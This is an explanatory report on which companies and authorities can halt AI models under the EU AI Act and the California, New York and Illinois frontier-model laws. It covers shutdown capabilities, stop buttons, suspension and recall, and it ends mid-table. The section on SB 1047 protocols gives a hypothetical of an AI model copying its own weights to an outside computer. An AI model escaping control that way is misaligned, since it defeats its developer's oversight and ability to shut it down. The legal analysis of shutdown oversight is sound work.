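# Who Decides to Stop an AI Model under Current AI Laws: Providers, Deployers and Authorities

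## What it means to stop a model, and who has a part in it

Some provisions of AI laws in the European Union and several US states leave the decision to stop an AI model to the company that made it or the business that uses it. Others let an official order a halt, and others require only that the company publish its safety plans and report serious incidents. The main texts are the EU AI Act and three state laws on the most powerful models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's governor vetoed a fifth text, SB 1047, in 2024, but it set out a shutdown requirement in more detail than any of the others.

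### Models and systems

A model is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers called weights that determine how an input becomes an output. A system is the finished product that people use, which combines the model with a screen, instructions, filters and links to other software. Thousands of systems can use the same model.

A developer might train a language model and offer the public a chatbot that runs on it. A software firm pays for access to the same model over the internet and builds an assistant that reads loan applications. A bank subscribes to the assistant, and its loan officers use it every day. This example involves one model, two systems and three companies. A fault in the model will probably show up in both the chatbot and the loan assistant. But if the software firm has connected the assistant to the wrong customer files, the fault is only in the assistant,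 and switching off the model would needlessly take down the chatbot too.

The EU AI Act defines AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different downstream products. That definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

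The state laws distinguish models from systems less clearly. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of machine-based system, in words close to the EU's definition of a system. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. The developer's model in the example may well exceed it, in which case the state laws apply to that developer. They have no separate category for the software firm's loan assistant.

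### Companies and authorities

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A person or body that puts an AI system into service under its own name is also its provider. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The July 2026 amendment did not change either definition from the original law, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces.

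In the example, the developer is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The software firm is the provider of the loan assistant (a "downstream provider", since it integrates a model into a system), and the bank is a deployer. Someone who asks the chatbot for a recipe at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. Roles depend on what a company does, so one company can hold several. If the bank had commissioned its own assistant and put it into service under its own name, it would be the provider as well as the deployer. The Act also covers importers and distributors, who bring other companies' systems to the EU market or supply them there.

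American state law gives roles to fewer parties. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The bank has no role. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *Toward a Federal Framework* that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047 also placed them on auditors and companies that supply computing power.

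The state laws and EU law use "deploy" differently. Under the state laws, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party. In EU law, the deployer is the user. When the developer in the example sells access to the software firm, it deploys the model in California's sense, but the deployer in the EU sense is the bank.

Several public bodies also have a part. In the EU, each country's market surveillance authorities check AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models and some of the systems that run on them. In the United States, developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. Once the newer laws take effect, reports will also go to an office within New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general.

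### Ways of stopping

"Stopping a model" can mean at least seven different acts, and someone who can perform one often cannot perform another.

The earliest way to stop a model is to end its training. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer can halt it at any point. If the developer rents the chips, the company that owns them can also halt the run by shutting them off. If the model is new, no customer would notice, because none use it yet. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, so training an unreleased model largely falls outside it. The state laws apply earlier, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model.

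Stopping inference, the running of a finished model on new inputs, has much wider effects. Whoever controls the machines that hold the weights can do it. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A decision by such a developer to stop inference disables the chatbot, the loan assistant and every other system that depends on the model.

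A developer that has published its weights for anyone to download can stop the copies on its own servers, but the others run until each holder turns them off. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reflects this difference in one narrow field, its new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A recital mentions providers that keep effective control of a system through a platform or a web interface. When users get around the safeguards, the recital calls for corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, taking into account how the provider released it, for instance as open source.

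A company can also cut off one customer and leave the model running. The developer can revoke the software firm's access, and the software firm can close the bank's account. A government can also block a group of users. On June 12, 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. It acted under export law, not under any of the AI laws compared here.

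Suspending use is the simplest step, and the deployer takes it. The bank tells its loan officers to work without the assistant for a day or a month. It needs no permission or technical help, and the software firm's other customers can keep using the system. Disabling goes further because it makes the system unusable. A provider can do this remotely if the system depends on the provider's servers or on a licence the provider controls. If the bank runs the assistant on its own computers with no connection to the software firm, only the bank can disable it.

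The AI Act takes the terms "withdrawal" and "recall" from product safety law. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Providers, importers and distributors can carry it out because they control supply. If the software firm withdraws its loan assistant, no new bank can buy it, but a bank that has already installed a copy can keep using it. Recall is any measure that aims to return a system from deployers to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. In practice, recalling the bank's copy may need the bank's cooperation. The difference between withdrawal and recall is smaller for online services, because a provider that ends the supply usually ends the use at the same time. Both definitions apply to AI systems, and the Act has no equivalent definition for models.

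A data centre operator has the most direct physical control over a model, because it can cut the power, but it may have no legal role in stopping a model that belongs to somebody else. The AI Act's list of "operators" includes providers, product manufacturers, deployers and distributors, but not companies that merely rent out computing power. The text of SB 1047 in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using to train or run models.

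### Four legal forms

A law can deal with these acts in four ways:

- A shutdown capability is the technical ability to stop a model or system. A law can require it without saying when anyone must use it. SB 1047 would have required developers to have one before they began training.
- A duty to stop obliges a company or other body to halt by its own decision once a stated condition occurs. The AI Act contains a small, clear example: police who start live facial recognition in an emergency, before they have authorisation, must stop at once if the judge or independent authority then refuses it.
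- A power to order a stop is the legal authority of an official body or a court to make a company halt. EU market surveillance authorities have such a power over AI systems.
- A duty to publish and report obliges a company to tell the public how it manages risk and to tell the state when something has gone wrong. SB 53 is mainly a law of this kind.

A law can include any one of these without the others. Suppose the developer in the example learns that criminals are using its model to break into hospital networks. If the law requires only a shutdown capability, the developer must be able to shut the model down, but that law doesn't require it to do so. If the law also requires the developer to report the attacks, officials will learn of them within days, but they still won't have the authority to halt the model.

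A duty to stop a model under a certain condition would change the developer's position, but the developer would still judge whether that condition had occurred. If it judged wrongly, it might face a penalty months later, but the model would keep running until then unless an authority could order it stopped. An authority may validly order the developer to stop a model whose weights have been public for a year, but the downloaded copies will keep working because the developer cannot disable them.

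### Which laws apply now

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus added two more bans from December 2, 2026, on sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

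The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. High-risk systems are those for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and those tied to products that EU safety law already regulates. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. Once they apply, most high-risk systems already on the market will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

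California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) noted that the bill covered both developers and the companies that supply their computing power. Newsom objected that it singled out large and expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller specialised ones, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which the law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers.

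Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the amended text from the New York State Senate.

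Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law but delays two of the main duties, the published safety framework and the yearly independent audit, until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. For the rest of 2026, only California's law is in effect.

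| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, applying in stages | Prohibitions: February 2, 2025 (two more from December 2, 2026). General-purpose model duties: August 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026. High-risk duties: December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| California SB 1047 | Never became law | Veto: September 29, 2024 |
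| California SB 53 | In force | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in effect | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in effect | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

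## Requiring the ability to shut down: California's vetoed SB 1047 and the EU stop function

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a very large model before they began training it. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), that August. It applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. If another company fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model, and that company became its developer. The most advanced models of mid-2024 had used only about a tenth as much computing power as the main threshold, according to an analysis for lawmakers, the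 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

### The definition of a full shutdown

A "full shutdown" meant that all of the following stopped operating:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model controlled by a developer
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer

Derivatives were copies of the model, including exact copies, copies fine-tuned below the threshold and copies combined with other software. For the developer in the earlier example, a full shutdown would have meant halting its training run and switching off every copy of the model on its own servers. The software firm and the bank would have had no say, although their loan assistant would have stopped working too.

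SB 1047 would have required a developer to have the shutdown capability before initial training began, so the developer could have interrupted the first training run as well as the finished product. The shutdown had to be possible "promptly", but the bill set no time limit and no method. The Assembly committee expected developers to put the capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, not in the model itself. A developer could presumably have complied by being able to cut off its own servers.

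A shutdown can also do damage, so the bill would have required developers to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If a water utility relied on the model to run its pumps, the developer might have warned the utility first or switched off its copy last. The bill gave no rule for weighing the disruption against the danger of leaving the model running, so the developer would have made that judgement as well.

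### Conditions written by the developer

SB 1047 would have required each developer to write a safety and security protocol before training, describing in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". The bill itself listed no events that obliged a developer to shut down. Developers would also have had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and give California's Attorney General the full version on request.

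The protocol could have obliged a developer to use its ability to shut down a model. The bill required the developer to implement its protocol as written and to make senior staff responsible for compliance. Suppose the developer had written that it would shut down any model that copied its own weights to an outside computer. If a model had done this and managers had left it running, the developer would have broken its protocol, and the Attorney General could have sued. If the protocol had not mentioned such an event, the Attorney General would have needed a broader argument, for instance that the developer had not taken reasonable care to prevent critical harm.

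This left a lot to the developer, which could write narrow shutdown conditions and change them later if it followed the protocol's own procedure for changes and published any major revision within 30 days. The original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was slightly firmer because it called for the conditions that "would require" a full shutdown, not those under which the developer "would enact" one.

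The final bill included some protection against weak protocols. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A court could also have compared a developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with much narrower shutdown conditions than its competitors would have been in a weaker position, but the comparison would have been of little use if the whole industry had written narrow conditions.

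No official could have ordered a shutdown without going to court. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but only to oversee a state agency. That agency would have updated the computing thresholds, written rules for auditors and issued voluntary guidance, according to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. The original bill came closer to an emergency power, because it would have created a Frontier Model Division to advise on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response. Wiener later removed the division, as MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

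### The release ban and the courts

SB 1047 outright prohibited developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Developers also could not use such a model themselves, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on that scale from serious crimes that a model carried out with little human oversight, and other harms of similar severity. The threshold was high enough that criminals' use of a model to break into a few hospital networks would not necessarily have met it.

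SB 1047's ban on using a dangerous model or making it available would probably have continued to apply after the model's launch. Under an earlier version, developers had to "refrain from initiating" the public or commercial use of such a model. The Assembly committee objected that "refrain" arguably required only their best effort, and replaced that wording with the ban. On a natural reading, a developer that discovered an unreasonable risk months after release would have had to stop offering the model. That comes close to a duty to stop, although the developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable.

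The ban did not cover training. The original bill also prohibited developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, but the final text omitted that rule. A developer could therefore have kept training and testing a model that was too dangerous to release, unless its own protocol required it to stop.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued over any violation and asked for an injunction, a court order to change or stop the developer's conduct. The court could also have awarded damages and any other relief it considered appropriate. Most fines on developers would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. These fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30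 million.

The original bill expressly allowed a court to order the full shutdown of a model. It also allowed injunctions, including orders to delete a model's weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The final bill dropped that condition on injunctions and did not mention court orders to shut down a model or delete its weights. A court could probably still have ordered a shutdown under the final bill's general wording, but the Attorney General would first have had to bring a case and persuade a judge.

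### Operators of computing clusters

SB 1047 would have placed a similar requirement on companies that operate large computing clusters. It defined a cluster as a set of machines networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about twelve days.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to check the customer's identity and business purpose and keep records for seven years. It would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The June 2024 version applied this shutdown requirement only to training, and the final text extended it to finished models.

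Operators would not have had to write down when they would use their shutdown capability. The original bill mentioned "an emergency", but the final text specified no circumstances. An operator that never used the capability would not have broken this rule, whatever its customer's model was doing. If a developer rented an operator's chips, both companies would have been able to halt the same training run, and the bill had no rule on which of them should act. An operator that failed to meet the requirements would have faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million in total for related violations.

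### Open-weight models

SB 1047 originally defined a full shutdown to cover all copies and derivatives on every computer within a person's "custody, control, or possession". This alarmed people who worked with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control. A critic quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) asked how a shutdown could work once a third party had downloaded the model.

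The words "controlled by a developer" excluded those copies. The committee's June amendments applied the limit to derivatives, and the final text also applied it to the model itself. A developer that had published its weights would have needed only to be able to shut down the copies it still controlled. This limit fits a principle that Mozilla (2024) argued for in a letter published during the debate, that responsibility should reflect each company's ability to cause or reduce harm.

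But the limit also meant that a "full" shutdown could leave thousands of downloaded copies running. The bill also did not define "controlled", so it would have been unclear whether a developer had to be able to stop a copy that a cloud company had licensed and was running on its own machines.

Critics also objected to liability. In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published in August 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for other people's misuse. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that startups depend on such models because they cannot afford to train their own, and that opponents feared companies like Meta would stop releasing theirs openly. Even after the last amendments, a critic told MLex that the bill could slow or stop the release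 of open models.

These critics had a point, mainly because of the release ban rather than the shutdown requirement. The ban covered risks from derivatives and was not limited to those "controlled by a developer". Before publishing a model's weights, a developer would therefore have had to consider what strangers might turn the model into, and it could not have taken the weights back if it judged wrongly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety when others could fine-tune it with almost a third of the original computing power. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples.

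The final bill softened this burden by requiring developers to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety, and by excluding harms that their own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. Anyone who spent enough on fine-tuning to create a new covered model would have taken over responsibility for it. Even so, a cautious developer might have decided to keep its weights private.

### The veto

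Governor Newsom did not mention the shutdown requirement or open-weight models in his veto message. He wrote that the bill's focus on large, expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not people used the system for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

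Newsom agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. In vetoing the bill, Newsom therefore did not reject shutdown capabilities as such. Wiener replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments by AI companies are not enforceable and that the veto left them with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

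SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, does not require a shutdown capability. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have made developers disclose whether they had one, but the committee's *SB 53* (2025) no longer listed this duty. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, has since proposed requiring a shutdown capability.

### The EU stop function

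The EU AI Act bases its stop-function requirement on a system's purpose, which is closer to the approach Newsom wanted. The requirement applies to high-risk systems, whatever the size of the model inside them. The National Law Review notes that the listed high-risk uses include credit assessment, along with areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. The software firm's loan assistant will therefore probably have to meet the requirement when the rules for listed uses begin to apply on December 2, 2027.

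Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, overseers must be able to intervene in a system's operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a single output. For example, a loan officer who distrusts one recommendation can reject it without stopping the assistant. The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so they can take different forms in different systems.

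The EU rule requires the stop function to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", which makes a safe halt part of the design. If an AI system controls traffic lights, for example, a safe halt might mean returning them to fixed timings, because switching them off could cause accidents. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to consider disruption when they carried out a shutdown.

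The provider designs the stop function. Before selling the system, it must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. It must also describe these measures in the instructions for use. The software firm might add a button that freezes the assistant and a procedure for passing unfinished loan applications to staff.

The deployer appoints the overseers. The bank must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them, but it can otherwise organise the work as it likes. Authority matters because an employee who has a stop button but needs three managers' permission to press it may not be able to oversee the system effectively.

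When the bank's overseer presses the button, the loan assistant stops running at that bank. Other banks can keep using their own copies or accounts, and the developer's model keeps running for the chatbot and every other customer. Article 14 regulates the high-risk system, so it does not require the developer to make the underlying model stoppable. A separate provision requires the developer and the software firm to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The agreement might help the firm build a reliable stop function, but it would not give the firm or the bank the power to switch off the model.

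Article 14 also lacks SB 1047's requirement to be able to halt training, because its stop function is for systems in use.

The EU requirement does, however, go further than SB 1047 in one respect. If the software firm had built its assistant on downloaded weights and the bank ran it on its own computers, the model's developer could not shut down that copy, and SB 1047 would not have required the developer to have that ability. The bank's overseer could still stop the assistant, because the EU requires the stop function in the system itself, regardless of who trained the model.

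Article 14 requires the provider to include a stop function where one is necessary, even if nobody ever uses it, but does not specify when the overseer must use it. An overseer who has a stop button and ignores an obvious fault therefore does not break Article 14. The bank's obligation to suspend a dangerous system comes from Article 26.

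## The duty of providers and deployers to stop under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must correct or remove it if it breaks the Act's rules (Article 20), and the deployer must suspend it if it may be dangerous (Article 26(5)). Neither duty applies until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the Act requires companies to stop only what Article 5 bans.

### The provider's duty to correct or remove

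Under Article 20, a provider's duty begins when it considers, or has reason to consider, that a high-risk system it has placed on the market or put into service does not conform to the Act. The words "has reason to consider" mean that evidence can trigger the duty even when the provider believes the system conforms. For example, if three banks tell a software firm that its loan assistant rejects almost every applicant over 60, the firm has reason to consider that the assistant does not conform, even if its managers insist that the pattern is a coincidence.

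The Act also requires a provider to look for such evidence by running a post-market monitoring system, through which it collects and reviews experience with its products. According to the definition in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

The provider's duty under Article 20 depends on whether a system breaches the Act, not on whether it is dangerous. A system with incomplete technical documentation does not conform, even if it is harmless. In theory, a system could also meet every requirement and still hurt someone, and Article 20 would not oblige the provider to stop it. This should be rare, because the requirements include risk management, accuracy and human oversight, and a serious danger will usually point to a failure in one of them.

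Once the duty begins, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as necessary. It could correct the loan assistant, for instance, by retraining it or changing its settings.

The provider chooses among the corrective actions "as appropriate", without needing approval from an official or its customers. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 20* describes the trigger slightly more broadly than the law does, as suspected or confirmed non-compliance.

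The provider must inform its distributors of a breach and, where applicable, the deployers, the importers and its authorised representative. It doesn't have to tell the authorities about every breach, so it could fix a gap in its paperwork without any official hearing of it. But if the provider becomes aware that the system presents a risk under Article 79(1), broadly a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the risk if there was one. It must also inform the market surveillance authorities and any notified body (an independent assessor) that certified the system.

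### The deployer's duty to suspend

The deployer's duty has a lower threshold than the provider's and leaves less choice. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the current wording, requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may result in a risk under Article 79(1), it must suspend use. In that case, the bank must stop using the assistant while it investigates, even if it hasn't found the cause or shown that the assistant breaks the Act.

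The duty to suspend under Article 26(5) covers risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. If loan officers violate the firm's instructions by using the assistant to screen job applicants, this duty does not clearly apply. But Article 26(1) requires the bank to make sure its staff follow the instructions, so the bank would still have to end that use.

A deployer that sees a risk must, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and must suspend its use of the system. The Act mentions the notices first, but it does not rank them or make the suspension wait for a reply. Grammatically, "without undue delay" applies only to the notices, but it would make little sense for a deployer to report a danger promptly and suspend the system weeks later.

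The order of notification is stricter for serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The deployer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, applies to the deployer with the necessary changes. The bank would then have to report in the firm's place. The bank's duty to suspend use doesn't depend on whether the firm answers.

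Special rules apply to banks and police forces. A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. This exception mentions only monitoring, so the bank would probably still have to suspend the assistant and report the risk. Police forces don't have to disclose sensitive operational data in their reports.

Article 26(5) does not specify when a suspension ends. The bank could presumably start using the assistant again once it no longer had reason to expect a risk, for example after a repair, and it would not need official permission.

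Article 26 also requires deployers to stop in two narrower cases. A public authority must not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system should be registered in the EU database but is not. Police who search recorded footage with facial recognition must generally obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop that use at once and delete the personal data linked to it.

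Once the software firm learns of the risk from the bank's report, it must investigate and may then have to act for all its customers.

### Importers, distributors and representatives

Under Article 23, an importer that has sufficient reason to consider that a system does not conform, or that the system or its documents are falsified, must not place it on the market until it conforms. Article 23 does not require the importer to withdraw a system it has already placed on the market. If the system presents a risk, the importer must inform the provider, the provider's representative and the authorities.

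Distributors, such as a reseller of the loan assistant, have duties before and after a sale. Under Article 24, a distributor that has reason to think a system fails the high-risk requirements must not supply the system until it meets them. If the distributor has already supplied the system, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that the provider, the importer or another responsible company does so. A reseller usually can't repair software that someone else wrote, so it will probably stop selling the system and press the provider to act. These duties depend on the information the distributor already has, so the distributor doesn't have to test the system.

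A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it makes a high-risk system available there. The representative has no duty to stop the system. But if it has reason to consider that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the market surveillance authority why. The provider then lacks the representative the law requires.

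### Repairing a system without stopping it

The words "as appropriate" probably allow a provider to keep a system running while repairing it, at least in some cases. Correction is the first of the four options in Article 20, and the article does not require a pause. By contrast, deployers "shall suspend", and importers and distributors must hold a system back until it conforms, so lawmakers evidently knew how to require a halt but did not write one into Article 20. A strict rule might also force a hospital to stop using a useful diagnostic system overnight just because its provider had left a page out of the documentation.

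The provider's choice is limited because the corrective action must be immediate and sufficient. If retraining the loan assistant would take three months, and it would illegally reject older applicants in the meantime, a promise to retrain it would hardly be the "necessary" action. The firm would have to disable the assistant or at least the faulty function. An authority or court could also find later that the firm's choice was not "appropriate".

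The provider can therefore keep a system running while it repairs a harmless or quickly fixed fault, but not a serious and lasting one. For faults in between, the provider's own judgement stands until an authority intervenes. Official guidance may not settle these cases, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus lists Articles 25 and 26 among the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but not Article 20.

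The provider's duty to inform others provides some check on its choice. A distributor told that a system fails the high-risk requirements has reason to stop selling it, and a bank told of a fault that may harm applicants has reason to suspend use. So even if the software firm decided to repair its assistant while it was running, its customers might have to switch it off. But Article 20 does not specify how much detail the notice must contain, so a bank told only of a "conformity issue" might not realise that it had to stop using the system.

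### When a deployer becomes the provider

In three situations, Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party.

In the first case, the company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. If the bank sells the loan assistant to smaller banks under its own brand, it becomes the provider. The Act allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently, which could leave the repair work with the software firm.

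The second is a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the bank retrained the assistant on its own customer records and this made it less accurate, the bank could become the provider of the retrained version. An update that the firm had planned and assessed in advance would not count.

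A company also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, the bank would become the provider if it set up the developer's public chatbot to decide which customers get loans.

In each case the new provider takes on the duty under Article 20 to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it keeps its duties for the versions that other customers use. A flaw in shared code could therefore oblige two companies to act, each for its own version.

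The company that takes over the duty may be unable to repair the system. The bank can stop using the chatbot for loans, but it can't retrain the model behind it. The Act therefore requires the original provider to cooperate, and the Digital Omnibus set out this duty in more detail. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The Omnibus also introduced fines for failing to cooperate.

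None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider could presumably do this with a sentence in its terms of use. The bank would then be fully responsible for a system it could not repair, and its only realistic option would be to stop using it.

Article 25 has a separate rule for products. For example, a company that sells a medical device under its own name counts as the provider of a high-risk AI safety component it sells with the device.

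### What the postponement leaves

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The developer's general chatbot is high-risk only if someone gives it a high-risk purpose. Article 20 does not apply to general-purpose models as such. Publishing a high-risk system under a free and open-source licence does not exempt it from these duties.

The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for listed uses, including the loan assistant's, by 16 months. If the loan assistant started giving dangerous results today, the AI Act would not require the software firm to correct it or the bank to suspend it. Either company could still act voluntarily or because their contract required it. EU laws on data protection, consumer protection and product safety still apply, and some might require the companies to act. But these laws are not designed around the split between the provider and the deployer of an AI system.

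The gap will last much longer for older systems whose design does not change significantly, because they are exempt. According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. If the software firm lawfully sells one copy of its assistant in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design in 2030 without a duty to correct or withdraw it under Article 20. The exemption extends to deployers, so the bank would not have to suspend that version under Article 26(5) either.

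A repair that significantly changes an exempt system's design would bring the system under all the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment. A firm might therefore prefer a small patch to a thorough redesign, even if the redesign would be safer.

The Omnibus also narrowed the duties for AI in products. It moved machinery to a group of products to which Articles 20 and 26 do not apply. The Commission must write AI requirements into machinery law instead, but the provisions it must reflect there include neither article, so any duty to stop will have to come from machinery law itself. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit Articles 17 to 25 where existing product law protects people at least as well. This could displace the provider's duty under Article 20 to correct or remove a system, but not the deployer's duty under Article 26 to suspend it.

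### The bans that already apply

Article 5 already works as a duty to stop, because it prohibits companies from placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them. For example, an employer using AI to read its workers' emotions had to stop by February 2, 2025, unless the system was used for medical or safety reasons. The exemption for older high-risk systems does not apply to Article 5. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

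The ban on use clearly requires a deployer to stop, because continued use breaks the law. The provider's duty is slightly less clear. "Placing on the market" means making a system available for the first time, and recital 39 treats each unit as placed on the market separately. A provider must therefore stop supplying new copies of a banned system. Article 5 does not expressly require it to recall copies sold before the ban, but customers who hold them must stop any prohibited use.

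The newest bans took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Earlier that year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

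A provider breaks the new rules in two cases. The first is supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. The second is supplying a general tool, such as an ordinary image generator, that foreseeably and repeatably produces the material without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the tool from producing the material, and must correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. Recital 12 of the Omnibus mentions filters, training a model to refuse, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse.

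A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The same image generator can therefore be illegal to supply and legal to use:

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An app made to undress people in photos without their consent | Must not supply it | Must not use it for that purpose |
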